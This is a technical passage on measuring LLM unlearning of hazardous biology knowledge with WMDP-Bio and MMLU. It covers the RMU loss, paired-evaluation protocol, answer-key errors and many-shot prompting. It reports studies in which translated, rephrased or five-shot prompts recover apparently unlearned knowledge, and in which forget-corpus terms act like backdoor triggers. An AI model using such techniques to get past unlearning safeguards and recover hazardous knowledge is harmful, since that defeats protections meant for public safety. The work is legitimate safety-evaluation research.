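The same arithmetic applies to systems that block questions without changing the model's weights. *ICCU* describes one such filter, which refused 3.3% of MMLU questions when run on Qwen3-14B. Even at that low overall rate, the filter would be refusing 22% of the questions in the ten biology and health subjects if all its refusals fell there.

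### Measuring the ground between the exams

Even a near-domain score counts anatomy and virology as equally close to biological weapons. Rinberg and colleagues built a finer measure by extracting 584 topics from the WMDP-Bio questions and finding the thousand Wikipedia articles most similar to each. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote five multiple-choice questions about each article, giving 352,961 different questions. For influenza B, the nearest articles are about other influenza viruses, followed by common-cold viruses and then subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing. After about the 500th, the articles are no longer related to the topic.

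They gave the questions to Llama 3 8B and to versions of it that other researchers had modified with eight unlearning methods. All eight versions lost the most accuracy on questions close to the target, and nearly all did better as distance increased. Accuracy recovered smoothly with ELM, while TAR and GradDiff caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found only minimal losses. ELM's pattern was nearly identical on three other models, so the damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

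MMLU did not detect the losses far from the target, which is a little surprising because a broad exam should detect broad damage. One possible reason is that questions drawn from Wikipedia articles often concern obscure facts, which may be easier to disturb than textbook material.

The generated questions also have flaws. The right answer is C for 44% of them and A for only 10%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons because the original and unlearned models answer the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning does not change how strongly a model favors each letter. A damaged model that mostly guessed C would score much higher than one that mostly guessed A. Paid online workers who were given the relevant facts still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so some may be unclear.

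### Wrong answers in the answer key

MMLU also contains errors, and they are most common in virology. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and they estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, 57 of the 100 were faulty. The answer key was wrong for 33, another 16 had unclear wording in the question or the options, and the remaining eight had either no right answer or several. The official answer to one question is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The experts did not always agree about virology, so 57 is approximate, but the next-worst subject, logical fallacies, had only 26 faulty questions.

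These errors keep virology scores low, even for strong models. Ten leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 60% on the full virology set, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults. The four models that Li and colleagues tested also scored close together on virology, between 50% and 58%, although their overall MMLU scores ranged from 58% for Zephyr-7B to 83% for GPT-4. Zephyr-7B's fall from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology therefore took it from near the practical maximum to chance.

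Errors in the answer key are the same before and after unlearning, so they can't easily create a false loss. They mostly make a real loss look smaller. Researchers could count only the 43 virology questions that passed the audit, but a score on 43 questions has a margin of error of up to 15 points, so it would reliably detect only a collapse in accuracy. The other near-domain subjects contain far fewer errors, except for human aging.

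### Memorised questions and high scores

MMLU's questions have been public since 2020, so models may have seen them in training. A model that had memorised the answers could keep its score after losing some of the knowledge behind them. Gema and colleagues suspect memorisation because, in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. That should be hard for a model that hasn't seen the official answers.

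The faulty questions in law and formal logic are only weak evidence that models have memorised MMLU. Of the 18 faulty law questions, 11 have more than one right answer and only two have a wrong answer key, and formal logic is similar. On questions with several right answers, a model that knew the subject could often give the official answer just by choosing one of them. Memorisation is still likely, because the exam has been copied so widely.

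Strong models also score close to the maximum on MMLU. Before unlearning, the Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 models that Jin and colleagues used scored 82.4% and 85.0%, not far below the estimate for human experts. As with WMDP-Bio, this ceiling matters more for ranking models than for detecting a loss. MMLU's questions also stop at roughly the level of a professional exam. A strong model could lose specialist knowledge of immunology or vaccine design and still answer textbook questions about both, so its MMLU score would not change.

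### What a choice among four letters can't reveal

After unlearning, a model can keep most of its MMLU score and still fail a test that requires written solutions. Jin and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution. An unlearning method called CEU lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score only from 82.4% to 81.0%, but lowered its GSM8K score from 85.8% to 3.8%. When they used another method, GD, to remove cybersecurity knowledge, Qwen3.5 kept 78.6% on MMLU and did about as well as before on two other multiple-choice tests, but scored zero on GSM8K. Their marking accepted only answers in a set form, so the zero may include solutions that were right but badly laid out. Even so, users would notice that the model could no longer finish a school problem in the required form.

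The difference arises because an answer letter is one token, while a written solution may take a hundred or more. If unlearning gave every token a 2% chance of an error that ruins the answer, the model would still choose the right letter 98% of the time, but it would complete a 100-token solution correctly only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

Researchers therefore add other tests to MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues report PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, Jin and colleagues use HellaSwag, GSM8K and IFEval, and Li and colleagues use MT-Bench:

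| Test | What the model has to do | Damage it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation of an everyday scene | Loss of common sense |
| PIQA | Choose the practical way to do a physical task | Loss of everyday physical knowledge |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | Trouble following a longer text |
| GSM8K | Write out solutions to school mathematics problems | Broken writing or step-by-step reasoning |
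| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check | Failure to do as the user asks |
| MT-Bench | Hold a short conversation, which another AI model grades | Loss of fluency and helpfulness |

The first two are also multiple-choice tests, so they add new content but share some of MMLU's inability to detect bad writing. At least one test should require the model to write at length. None of the six focuses on biology, so they can't replace a near-domain score.

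A model can also fail MMLU without having lost any knowledge. Inspect Evals grades the text a model writes and does not compare the probabilities of the four answer letters. In a trial on 200 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 84%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% because it wrote out its reasoning when the program required only a letter. If unlearning made a model more verbose in this way, its score would fall as if it had lost knowledge. Smaller differences in procedure also matter when the loss being measured is one or two points. Mai and Liang retested 25 models with standard prompts and got scores that differed from the developers' published scores by up to five points.

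## How is a paired evaluation set up?

A change of procedure can shift an MMLU score by more than unlearning does, so a paired evaluation has to hold everything constant except the unlearning. The experimenter chooses a model, two sets of texts and two tests, scores the model on both tests, applies the unlearning method, and scores the model again in the same way. The experimenter must not use the test questions in the unlearning or in deciding how to do it, or the final scores will look better than they should.

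### The protocol, step by step

The original test of RMU on Zephyr-7B shows the usual order:

| Step | What Li and colleagues used |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a model | Zephyr-7B |
| 2. Choose a forget corpus | Biology papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions |
| 3. Choose a retain corpus | Wikitext |
| 4. Choose a forget test and a retain test | WMDP-Bio and MMLU |
| 5. Measure before | Zero-shot, with a standard testing program |
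| 6. Unlearn | RMU |
| 7. Measure after | The same program, prompts and scoring |
| 8. Add controls | Three other unlearning methods, a chemistry exam and a conversation test |

The model needs open weights because the method changes them. It also needs to start with a WMDP-Bio score well above 25%, the score expected from random guessing, because otherwise the test couldn't show a loss of knowledge.

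Unlearning uses the corpora, and the tests then measure its effect. For the forget corpus, Li and colleagues collected the papers that the experts had used to write the questions, from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They also built a retain corpus of general biology papers, leaving out everything in the forget corpus and any paper with keywords from the questions' topics. For RMU, they replaced these general biology papers with Wikitext to avoid reteaching the model what RMU was removing, but they released the papers in the hope that later methods could use them better.

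### RMU's two-part loss

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers from which the later layers work out what comes next. RMU spoils the activations of hazardous text at one layer and holds those of other text steady. It does so by training the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired state. The loss has a forget part and a retain part:

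L_forget = average over texts x_f in D_forget of (1/n_f) × Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over texts x_r in D_retain of (1/n_r) × Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The symbols have these meanings:

- D_forget and D_retain are the forget and retain corpora, x_f and x_r are single texts from them, and n_f and n_r are the numbers of tokens in those texts.
- Σₜ means a sum over every token t in the text.
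- M_updated(t) is the activation of token t at a chosen layer, ℓ, in the model under training. M_frozen(t) is the activation of the same token at the same layer in an untouched copy.
- u is a random direction of length one, which the program draws once and then keeps. c sets how far along that direction the activations should go.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two activations, or between an activation and the point c·u.
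- α sets how much the retain part counts.

The forget part pushes the activations for every token of a biology paper towards the same meaningless point, c·u. The direction seems not to matter. The earlier version of the method, CUT, steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations larger. Later layers apparently process activations of that size poorly. The retain part is zero at the start, when the two copies of the model are identical, and grows only if the model begins to process Wikitext differently.

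For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues set ℓ to 7, c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They changed only the feed-forward weights in layers 5 to 7, because they think a model encodes knowledge in its feed-forward blocks. To remove cybersecurity knowledge as well, they alternated updates between biology and cybersecurity. In a check on Yi-34B, activations on the hazardous texts rose sharply after about 200 updates, while activations on general biology papers stayed close to the original model's, even though RMU had not trained on those papers.

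The balance between the two parts matters a great deal. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) describes a method with a similar pair of goals that changes the model's weights in a single calculation. Its retention setting, which controls how much the method prioritizes retention, was varied in a test about fictional authors. At zero, the method scored almost perfectly on forgetting, but the model's general usefulness score fell to zero. At 16 times the best value, the usefulness score was intact, but the forgetting score fell from 0.91 to 0.37. Researchers therefore have to search for a good setting, which creates another problem when the test scores guide the search.

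### Scoring under identical settings

Li and colleagues scored both exams with version 0.4.2 of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program. They used its default zero-shot prompt and option-letter scoring. Naming the program and version specifies many small choices about wording and layout, each of which could change the score.

The experimenter should run the "before" test too, rather than copy a score from the model's developer, who may have used a different prompt. Both tests should use the same number of solved examples, the same chat template (the markers that a chat model expects around each message), and the same numerical precision. In experiments on news articles and novels, Batorski and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights to four bits brought back much of the text that one unlearning method had seemed to remove.

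### Controls

A control helps to show whether a change in the scores came from targeted unlearning or from general damage. WMDP's 408 chemistry questions were a useful control for Li and colleagues, who unlearned only biology and cybersecurity. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on chemistry both before and after RMU. After SSD, one of the older methods, its score fell to 33.8%. That drop is well outside the margin of error of about five points, so SSD evidently damaged knowledge it was not meant to remove.

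Comparing two methods after the same number of training steps can favour the weaker one, because a model that has barely started to forget will usually keep a high MMLU score. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, avoid this when they test one part of their method. They run the method with and without that part and compare scores on retained knowledge at the point where both versions have forgotten equally. They also repeat their main experiments with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, because the result of a single run can be due to chance.

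### Keeping the questions for the test

Li and colleagues wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge, so they trained with RMU on papers and kept the WMDP-Bio questions for testing. The separation is incomplete because the experts wrote the questions from those same papers, but the training data includes none of the questions, their answer options or the correct letters.

A method that trains on the test questions themselves has an easier task, because it can teach the model to respond badly to their particular wording without affecting the knowledge behind them. A model trained this way could fail the question "Which of these animals lays eggs?" and still describe how a platypus incubates its eggs.

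Suppose a model scores 64% on WMDP-Bio, and a method trains on 80% of the questions. If the model then guesses on those and answers the others as well as before, its score on the full exam will be

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 64% = 32.8%

The model has lost only its answers to questions it was trained to get wrong, although this result looks like a success. Scoring the remaining 20% of the questions separately would expose the failure, because the model would still get 64% of them right.

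Researchers use "forget set" for both the training texts and the test questions, so it can be hard to tell from a paper which texts a method trained on. Batorski and colleagues call the WMDP-Bio questions the forget set, but also say they took the input for their edit from the WMDP-Bio forget corpus. The second statement suggests that they used the questions only for testing, though their wording leaves some doubt.

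Das and Roy clearly do use questions for unlearning, and they take precautions. Their method, LOCUS, finds the parts of a model that matter most for hazardous questions and changes only those. They split the questions at random into four separate parts:

| Share of questions | Use |
|---|---|
| 20% | Finding which parts of the model to change |
| 30% | Working out how those parts represent the hazardous knowledge |
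| 30% | Training the model to forget |
| 20% | Final testing only |

On the last part, the biology score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, fell from 64.8% to 37.8%. LOCUS had not trained on those questions, so the drop does not come only from disrupting the model on sentences used in training.

The split leaves only about 255 WMDP-Bio questions for testing, a fifth of the set, which gives a margin of error of about six points. Das and Roy report a much smaller spread of 0.9 points, but that covers only differences between runs. All three runs probably used the same test questions, because the untouched model's score varied by only 0.4 points, and scores on three different random fifths would typically have varied by nearly three. If so, averaging the runs does little to reduce the six-point margin.

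The other weakness is that a random split can put one question from a research paper in the training set and another from the same paper in the test set. The model may then do badly on the test question because LOCUS trained on a closely related one. Splitting by source paper or by topic would test more strictly whether forgetting spreads through the subject.

Das and Roy apply the same principle to retention. They used two sets of 2,048 harmless examples to determine what the method should protect, and neither set overlaps with the benchmarks that measure retained ability. If the retain corpus contained MMLU questions, training could preserve the MMLU score while the model lost other knowledge.

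### When forget and retain material overlap

The usual pair of tests asks hazardous and harmless questions separately, whereas real users mix them. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that this separation makes unlearning look better than it is. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. WMDP and TOFU, a test about fictional authors, appeared in 31% of the papers. Four papers relied on WMDP alone, although its creators had warned that this "may yield a false sense of model safety".

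Thaker and colleagues found problems using only coherent English questions on the benchmark's own subject, so exposing them does not take a determined attacker. When they replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget corpus, the score of a model unlearned on WMDP dropped sharply.

BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), extends this work to mixed questions, which they say belong on neither side. For example, Botox treats migraine, but it is also botulinum toxin, which can be used as a weapon. BLUR tests models on such overlap and includes texts for relearning tests.

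One BLUR test joins a forget question, which asks about knowledge the model should have lost, to a harmless one. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues rewrote biology and chemistry questions as open-ended ones and paired each with one of 713 harmless questions on seven college subjects. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in order, in the unlearned model's answer. Across five unlearning methods, this overlap was three to six times smaller when the forget question came first than when the harmless question stood alone.

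That result is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues do not report how the original model scores on the joined questions. In one of their examples, the original model states Euler's theorem one way when the question comes alone and quite differently when it follows a virology question. Some of the drop may therefore come from asking two questions at once. Most of the unlearned models also wrote badly when the questions were asked separately. After gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget texts, answers to the harmless questions had a perplexity of 108, compared with 1.4 for the original model's answers. Perplexity is higher when the original model assigns the text a lower probability, so 108 suggests near-gibberish. A model unlearned with gradient ascent still scored 58% on MMLU.

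The other BLUR test gives clearer results. It uses ordinary MMLU questions, but replaces one wrong option with a technical term from the forget corpus. In one example, "Mpro", the name of a viral protein, replaces a wrong answer to an algebra problem. The right answer is still there, and a model that had never studied hazardous biology should have no trouble choosing it.

| Method | Ordinary MMLU (%) | With a forget-corpus term as a wrong option (%) |
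|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| NPO | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| SCRUB | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| RMU | 61.0 | 49.7 |

RMU lost 11 points, while the other three methods hardly changed. A likely explanation is RMU's loss function, which trains the model to produce oversized activations on every token of a hazardous text. A single technical term may trigger them and disrupt the model's processing of the rest of the question. WMDP-Bio is full of such terms, so the same effect could account for part of RMU's low score there. The result also limits Thaker and colleagues' criticism, because three of the four methods passed a test whose outcome an ordinary MMLU score would not have predicted.

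Overlap can also make unlearning look worse than it is. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied MUSE, a benchmark in which models unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used a program to extract facts from the forget and retain texts, and found that about a third of the facts in the forget texts also appeared in the retain texts. An unlearned model should still know those shared facts, but a test that ignores the overlap would count each one as a failure. Including the shared facts raised a measure of leftover knowledge from 19.7% to 26.1%.

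The proportion is probably smaller for RMU's corpora, because specialist papers and general encyclopedia articles have less in common. The same check would still be worthwhile if the retain corpus were general biology papers.

### Choosing settings without using the final scores

Every unlearning method has settings to choose, and most produce checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a researcher tries many versions and reports the one with the best WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores, some of that version's advantage will be luck. For example, 65 models that all guess at random will average 25% on WMDP-Bio, but the lowest score will typically be about 22%.

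That kind of luck changes a score by only a few points. A search can distort the result more by finding model versions that exploit a quirk of the test, such as one that favours a letter that is seldom correct. Thaker and colleagues note that the lack of separate development questions encourages this fitting to the test.

Li and colleagues tuned RMU's α, searched for its best layer from the third to the last, and tried 150, 300 and 500 training batches. They plotted the results of a search on WMDP and MMLU, the same exams they used in their final comparison. They also searched 36 combinations of settings for LLMU, 36 for SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB, so the older methods had a reasonable chance to do well. RMU's score was similar on 122 withheld biology questions, which is also somewhat reassuring.

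*EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) automated the search for unlearning loss functions. A small language model wrote 10 loss functions, then 25 variations on the best five, then 30 variations on the best three of those. The program trained a model with each of the 65 candidates and ranked the candidates by the average of a forgetting score and a usefulness score from the benchmark's own evaluation. The winning loss for WMDP lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 73% to 25% on WMDP-Bio and from 65% to 53% on MMLU. SimNPO, an older method, reached the same WMDP-Bio score but lowered the MMLU score to 44%.

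To check for overfitting, Batorski and Swoboda also applied the loss that had won on TOFU to WMDP unchanged. The resulting model scored 33% on WMDP-Bio and 62% on MMLU. By their average of forgetting and usefulness, the TOFU loss did as well as the one they had selected on WMDP (0.645 against 0.640). Their advantage over the older methods therefore doesn't seem to come from selecting a loss on the final test.

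Small differences between the leading methods call for more caution. Batorski and colleagues report an average of 0.63 for GROM on the same model and call it the best of the methods compared. EvoMU, by two of the same researchers, has a higher average of 0.64 but is not in the comparison. A little extra tuning, or a different choice of rival methods, could easily produce a gap of 0.01.

The remedy is to set questions aside before starting. MMLU already has a validation set for this purpose. For WMDP-Bio, a researcher could use 300 questions to choose settings and checkpoints and report results only on the other 973. The margin of error at a score of 30% would rise only from about 2.5 points to 2.9. The researcher should also fix the stopping rule in advance. Das and Roy, for instance, always train for 100 steps and settle their design before they look at the final test questions.

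### What a report should state

Another researcher needs the following to repeat a paired evaluation:

- the exact model version, chat template and numerical precision
- the source, size and filtering of both corpora, and any overlap between them or with the tests
- which questions served for unlearning, for choosing settings and for the final scores
- the testing program and its version, the full prompt, the number of solved examples and the scoring rule
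- the final settings (for RMU, these include ℓ, c, α and the number of updates) and how many combinations the researchers tried for each method
- the rule for choosing the final checkpoint
- both scores before and after, with MMLU broken down by subject
- the number of runs, their random seeds, and whether the margins of error cover differences between runs, the limited number of questions, or both

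## What changes when MMLU is run with many solved examples?

Solved examples show a model how to set out its answers. If a model's MMLU score falls after unlearning but recovers when the prompt contains examples, the model probably still has the knowledge and had only stopped replying with a letter. If the score stays low, the model has more likely lost the knowledge. Unlearning researchers don't seem to have tried this with dozens of examples, so the case for many-shot MMLU rests on unlearning experiments with five examples and on many-shot studies of ordinary models.

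### Zero-shot and five-shot by convention

Li and colleagues ran both WMDP and MMLU zero-shot, and later unlearning papers mostly use the same setup. For example, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports scoring WMDP with the same testing program and its standard prompts to match the original benchmark. Batorski and Swoboda also apply one scoring rule to both WMDP and MMLU.

Outside unlearning research, MMLU is usually run five-shot, meaning with five solved examples in the prompt. Mai and Liang gave every model the same five examples for each subject. Two five-shot tests of the same model can still produce different scores. Mai and Liang cite a Gemini model that scored 71.8% in Google's own test and 65.2% in an outside group's. The prompting method can also change the score. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra with an elaborate prompting technique and 83.7% with the usual five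 examples.

### The case for more examples

An unlearned model may retain the fact that the platypus lays eggs and still fail to answer "B" to a multiple-choice question about it. It might begin a sentence, refuse, or write nonsense instead. Solved examples are an easy way to correct this without changing the model's weights, and a hundred of them should establish the answer format more firmly than five.

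*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that large numbers of examples help. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether financial news was negative, neutral or positive. In one test they replaced those labels with A, B and C, and in another they swapped the labels' meanings, so that "neutral" stood for negative news. With a few examples, the model did much worse than with the normal labels, but as the number approached 2,000, it did nearly as well. Many examples can therefore override a habit that a model acquired in training. Unlearning might leave behind a bad habit of the same kind, though this is only an analogy, because Gemini had not undergone unlearning.

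Solved examples don't always get a model to follow the answer format either. Mai and Liang found that Claude 3 still answered in full sentences after seeing the five examples, until they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." An experimenter who suspects a format problem should try a similar instruction before building a prompt thousands of tokens long.

### How often unlearned models fail to give a letter

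The case for many-shot MMLU depends on how much of a typical loss comes from formatting. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, measured this by scoring the same answers in two ways. Under strict marking, an answer counted only if the next token the model wrote was the right letter. Under option-letter scoring, every question got an answer, whatever the model would actually have written. These are the results for Zephyr-7B after RMU:

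| Test | Replies that were a letter (%) | Right under strict marking (%) | Right under option-letter scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 36.9 | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| 100 questions from MMLU | 95.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 |

The formatting failure occurs almost only on hazardous biology questions. On MMLU, only 5% of replies were not letters, so even a perfect set of examples could have fixed very little. If RMU is typical, many-shot prompting is more informative on WMDP-Bio than on MMLU.

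On the WMDP-Bio questions where the model did not reply with a letter, its most probable letter was right only 25.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so the missing letters do not seem to have concealed right answers. The model was right 39% of the time when it did reply with a letter, but this may only be because RMU had disrupted those questions least. Jang and colleagues conclude that the format of unlearned models' answers generally does not conceal knowledge.

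Results from ELM, another unlearning method, support the same conclusion. After ELM, about 90% of the model's replies were letters, but its accuracy was only about 30%, compared with 66.5% for the original Zephyr-7B. Putting five solved WMDP-Bio questions in the prompt did not restore the lost score after either method. This was a demanding test for RMU, because the examples were hazardous biology and may have triggered the disruption they were supposed to overcome.

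### Five examples and a tenfold rise

An earlier study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024), seems to contradict this. It reports that five-shot prompting or simple rephrasing can raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. Doshi and Cooper Stickland applied LLMU and RMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried about 40 variations on the prompt. Some put five solved MMLU questions from a subject such as law or mathematics before the test question. Others translated the question, turned it into a conversation or a poem, replaced its technical terms, or added irrelevant text.

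Their main score used strict marking, so any reply without an answer counted as wrong. They also report accuracy on the questions that the models did answer, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many those were. Llama-3 after LLMU scored 3.0% overall but 59.4% when it answered, so it must have answered about 5% of the questions. A fairer comparison would give the model 25% on the questions it didn't answer, as if it had guessed:

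adjusted score = strict score + 25% × share of questions not answered

For Llama-3 after LLMU, that is 3.0 + 0.25 × 95, or about 26.7%. The adjustment changes the picture for WMDP-Bio considerably:

| Model and method | Strict, zero-shot (%) | Strict, best prompt (%) | Adjusted, zero-shot (%) | Adjusted, best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 18.5 | 25.4 | 36.8 | 31.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 14.6 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 31.5 |
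| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 3.0 | 37.4 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 10.8 | 21.3 | 26.7 | 28.8 |

Three of the four rises mostly or entirely disappear. After RMU, five elementary mathematics examples nearly doubled Llama-3's strict score because the model answered more often. When it answered, it was right about 30% of the time, with or without the examples. The only large rise left is for LLMU on Llama-3, from about 27% to 43%, and it came from a translated prompt. The adjusted zero-shot score for RMU on Zephyr-7B, 30.3%, is almost identical to the 30.2% that Jang and colleagues got from option-letter scoring, so the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

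Doshi and Cooper Stickland chose their models in a way that made format damage more likely. They searched saved checkpoints for one that scored below 20% on the forget test while doing acceptably on MMLU and in conversation. (For RMU on Zephyr-7B, they used the model that Li and colleagues had released.) A model that always guesses a letter scores about 25%, so a strict score below 20% usually means the model often gives no letter. They also report only the best result from about 40 prompts for each model, which will be somewhat too high because the results are noisy.

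Their other experiment gives better support for solved examples. It tried to remove all of biology, using Wikipedia articles as the forget corpus, and tested the models on the ten biology and health subjects of MMLU. In three of the four cases, the best prompt contained five examples from another subject:

| Model, method and subject of the examples | Adjusted, zero-shot (%) | Adjusted, five-shot (%) | Original model (%) |
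|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU, high school physics | 28.5 | 38.8 | 64.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU, college chemistry | 31.6 | 49.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU, jurisprudence | 28.7 | 40.4 | 69.6 |

Here the scores rose by 10 to 18 points even after the adjustment. Five questions about jurisprudence can't teach a model anatomy, so the models must have kept some biology they weren't using in the zero-shot test. The adjusted figures are approximate because the original scores are averages over subjects, but rounding and averaging errors are unlikely to explain gains this large. A zero-shot MMLU score can therefore exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost, at least in the subjects that unlearning has damaged most.

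### Which tasks gain from many examples

Many solved examples seem to help an undamaged model only a little on exams like MMLU. Readers need to know this before interpreting a many-shot score from a damaged model.

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested ten open models with increasingly long prompts. Classification scores improved steadily. One classification task has 150 categories of request, so each new example may show the model a category it hasn't yet seen. Summarisation scores improved more slowly. Scores on translation and on ARC, a set of school science questions, barely improved, and results on science questions in general were inconsistent.

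Agarwal and colleagues got a more encouraging result on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gemini's accuracy rose substantially between 5 and 125 examples, then fell at 250. The test had only 198 questions, so a single score has a margin of error of about seven points, and they warn that results on it vary a good deal between runs. When Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, repeated the comparison on a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain had gone. Their results appear below with one from *AdapShot* (2026), which covers smaller models:

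| Model | Test | Fewer examples | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPQA | 57.1% with 8 | 56.7% with 250 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH500, competition mathematics | 86.3% with 8 | 82.3% with 400 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GSM8K, school mathematics | 94.5% with 8 | 95.1% with 400 |
| GPT-4.1 | Eight reasoning puzzles | 87.1% with 8 | 91.0% with 100 or 150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenBookQA, elementary science | 76% with 256 | 73% with 512 |

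Honda and colleagues chose the eight puzzles because many examples helped with them, so that row shows how much examples can help rather than how much they usually do. They suggest that a strong model already has the academic knowledge these exams test and needs only a few examples to use it, whereas the puzzles depend on spotting a pattern specific to the task. MMLU clearly belongs with the academic exams.

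These findings support using many-shot MMLU as a diagnostic test. If examples hardly change the original model's score, a big gain after unlearning is easy to attribute to repaired damage. But the findings also weaken the argument for using a hundred examples when five might be enough. GPT-4.1 made more formatting errors with hundreds of examples than with eight, perhaps because the long prompt interfered with following the required layout. Those errors were in written solutions, and option-letter scoring would not have counted them, but many-shot prompting is meant to remove formatting problems and shouldn't add new ones.

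### How the examples can mislead

A many-shot score can hide faults that users will encounter, because the solved examples correct them and users don't put a hundred solved questions before a request. A model that scores 45% zero-shot and 59% many-shot may have kept its knowledge but is still a worse product than the original. The zero-shot score is closer to what users will experience, so a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to see it.

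The examples can also supply facts, such as a piece of virology that a later test question may depend on. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that material in the prompt can bring back removed knowledge even after exact unlearning, where the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. If the examples were WMDP-Bio questions, the score would partly reflect what the model had just read. However, *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that leading unlearning methods often stop a model from using a removed fact even when the prompt contains the correct answer. Hazardous examples could therefore raise or lower the score, and it would be hard to tell which effect was at work.

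Biology in the examples may also trigger the unlearning effect on questions unrelated to biology. Thaker and colleagues found this for RMU when they put a term from the forget corpus among the options of ordinary MMLU questions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, ran a similar test on more methods, replacing a wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2". Accuracy fell relative to the original model by an average of 23% for RMU and two variants, and by an average of 43% for six methods that train a model to avoid certain responses, including versions of NPO. NPO lost less than one point on a similar test in the BLUR benchmark, so the size of the effect probably depends on how researchers set up each method.

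Dang and colleagues compare the term to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden rule planted in a model that makes it misbehave whenever a certain word appears. They also found that models lost more accuracy with larger values of c, the setting that determines how far RMU pushes the activations.

In a many-shot prompt, one such word among the examples would precede every question in the exam. It is unknown whether the word would do as much harm there as inside the question. Virology makes up only 1.18% of MMLU, but 100 examples drawn in proportion to the subjects would include at least one virology question about 70% of the time (1 − 0.9882¹⁰⁰), and about 15 questions from the ten biology and health subjects. An experimenter could then mistake a fault caused by the prompt for a loss of general knowledge.

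Long prompts also cause problems. Zou and colleagues found that many models were already getting worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks where finding a few similar examples is not enough, including mathematics, ARC and GPQA with explanations. Mistral-Large averaged 61.5% on these tasks with 1,000-token prompts and 16.7% with 128,000-token prompts. Older models such as Llama 2 can take only a few thousand tokens, and *AdapShot* reports that Llama-3.1-8B ran out of memory at 1,024 examples. Unlearning might also weaken a model's handling of long text, which would lower the many-shot score without any loss of knowledge.

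### Building a prompt with 100 examples

MMLU has enough spare questions to supply the examples. It provides five solved examples per subject, 285 in total, and none of them are in the test. The validation set adds 1,540 more, though an experimenter who uses it to choose unlearning settings should reserve some questions for that purpose. The validation questions average 27 per subject, so most subjects don't have 100 examples of their own. A many-shot prompt therefore has to mix subjects, so it differs from a five-shot prompt in subject matter as well as length.

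Leaving out the ten biology and health subjects removes most of the risk that the solved examples will supply relevant facts or trigger the unlearning effect. The other 47 subjects still have 235 examples. If the method also targets cybersecurity, computer security should be left out too. WMDP-Bio has no separate set of examples, and taking them from its 1,273 questions would shrink the test, so the same MMLU examples can be used for both tests. Doshi and Cooper Stickland's experiments show that examples from unrelated subjects can be enough to make a model answer.

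The prompt's length depends on the questions chosen. Zou and colleagues measured an average of 62 tokens per ARC example and at least 184 per GPQA example, so 100 examples would take about 6,200 tokens for ARC and at least 18,400 for GPQA. MMLU questions vary more in length, because some law and history questions include long passages and many others are a single line. A selection of 100 short MMLU questions should take roughly 10,000 tokens, safely below the length at which many of the models Zou and colleagues tested began to perform worse.

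Putting 10,000 tokens of examples before each of MMLU's 14,042 questions means processing about 140 million tokens per run. Software can avoid most of this by processing the shared examples once and storing the result. Even with such storage, in one of Honda and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 took 288 seconds with 150 examples compared with 158 seconds with eight, and the input cost 19 times as much.

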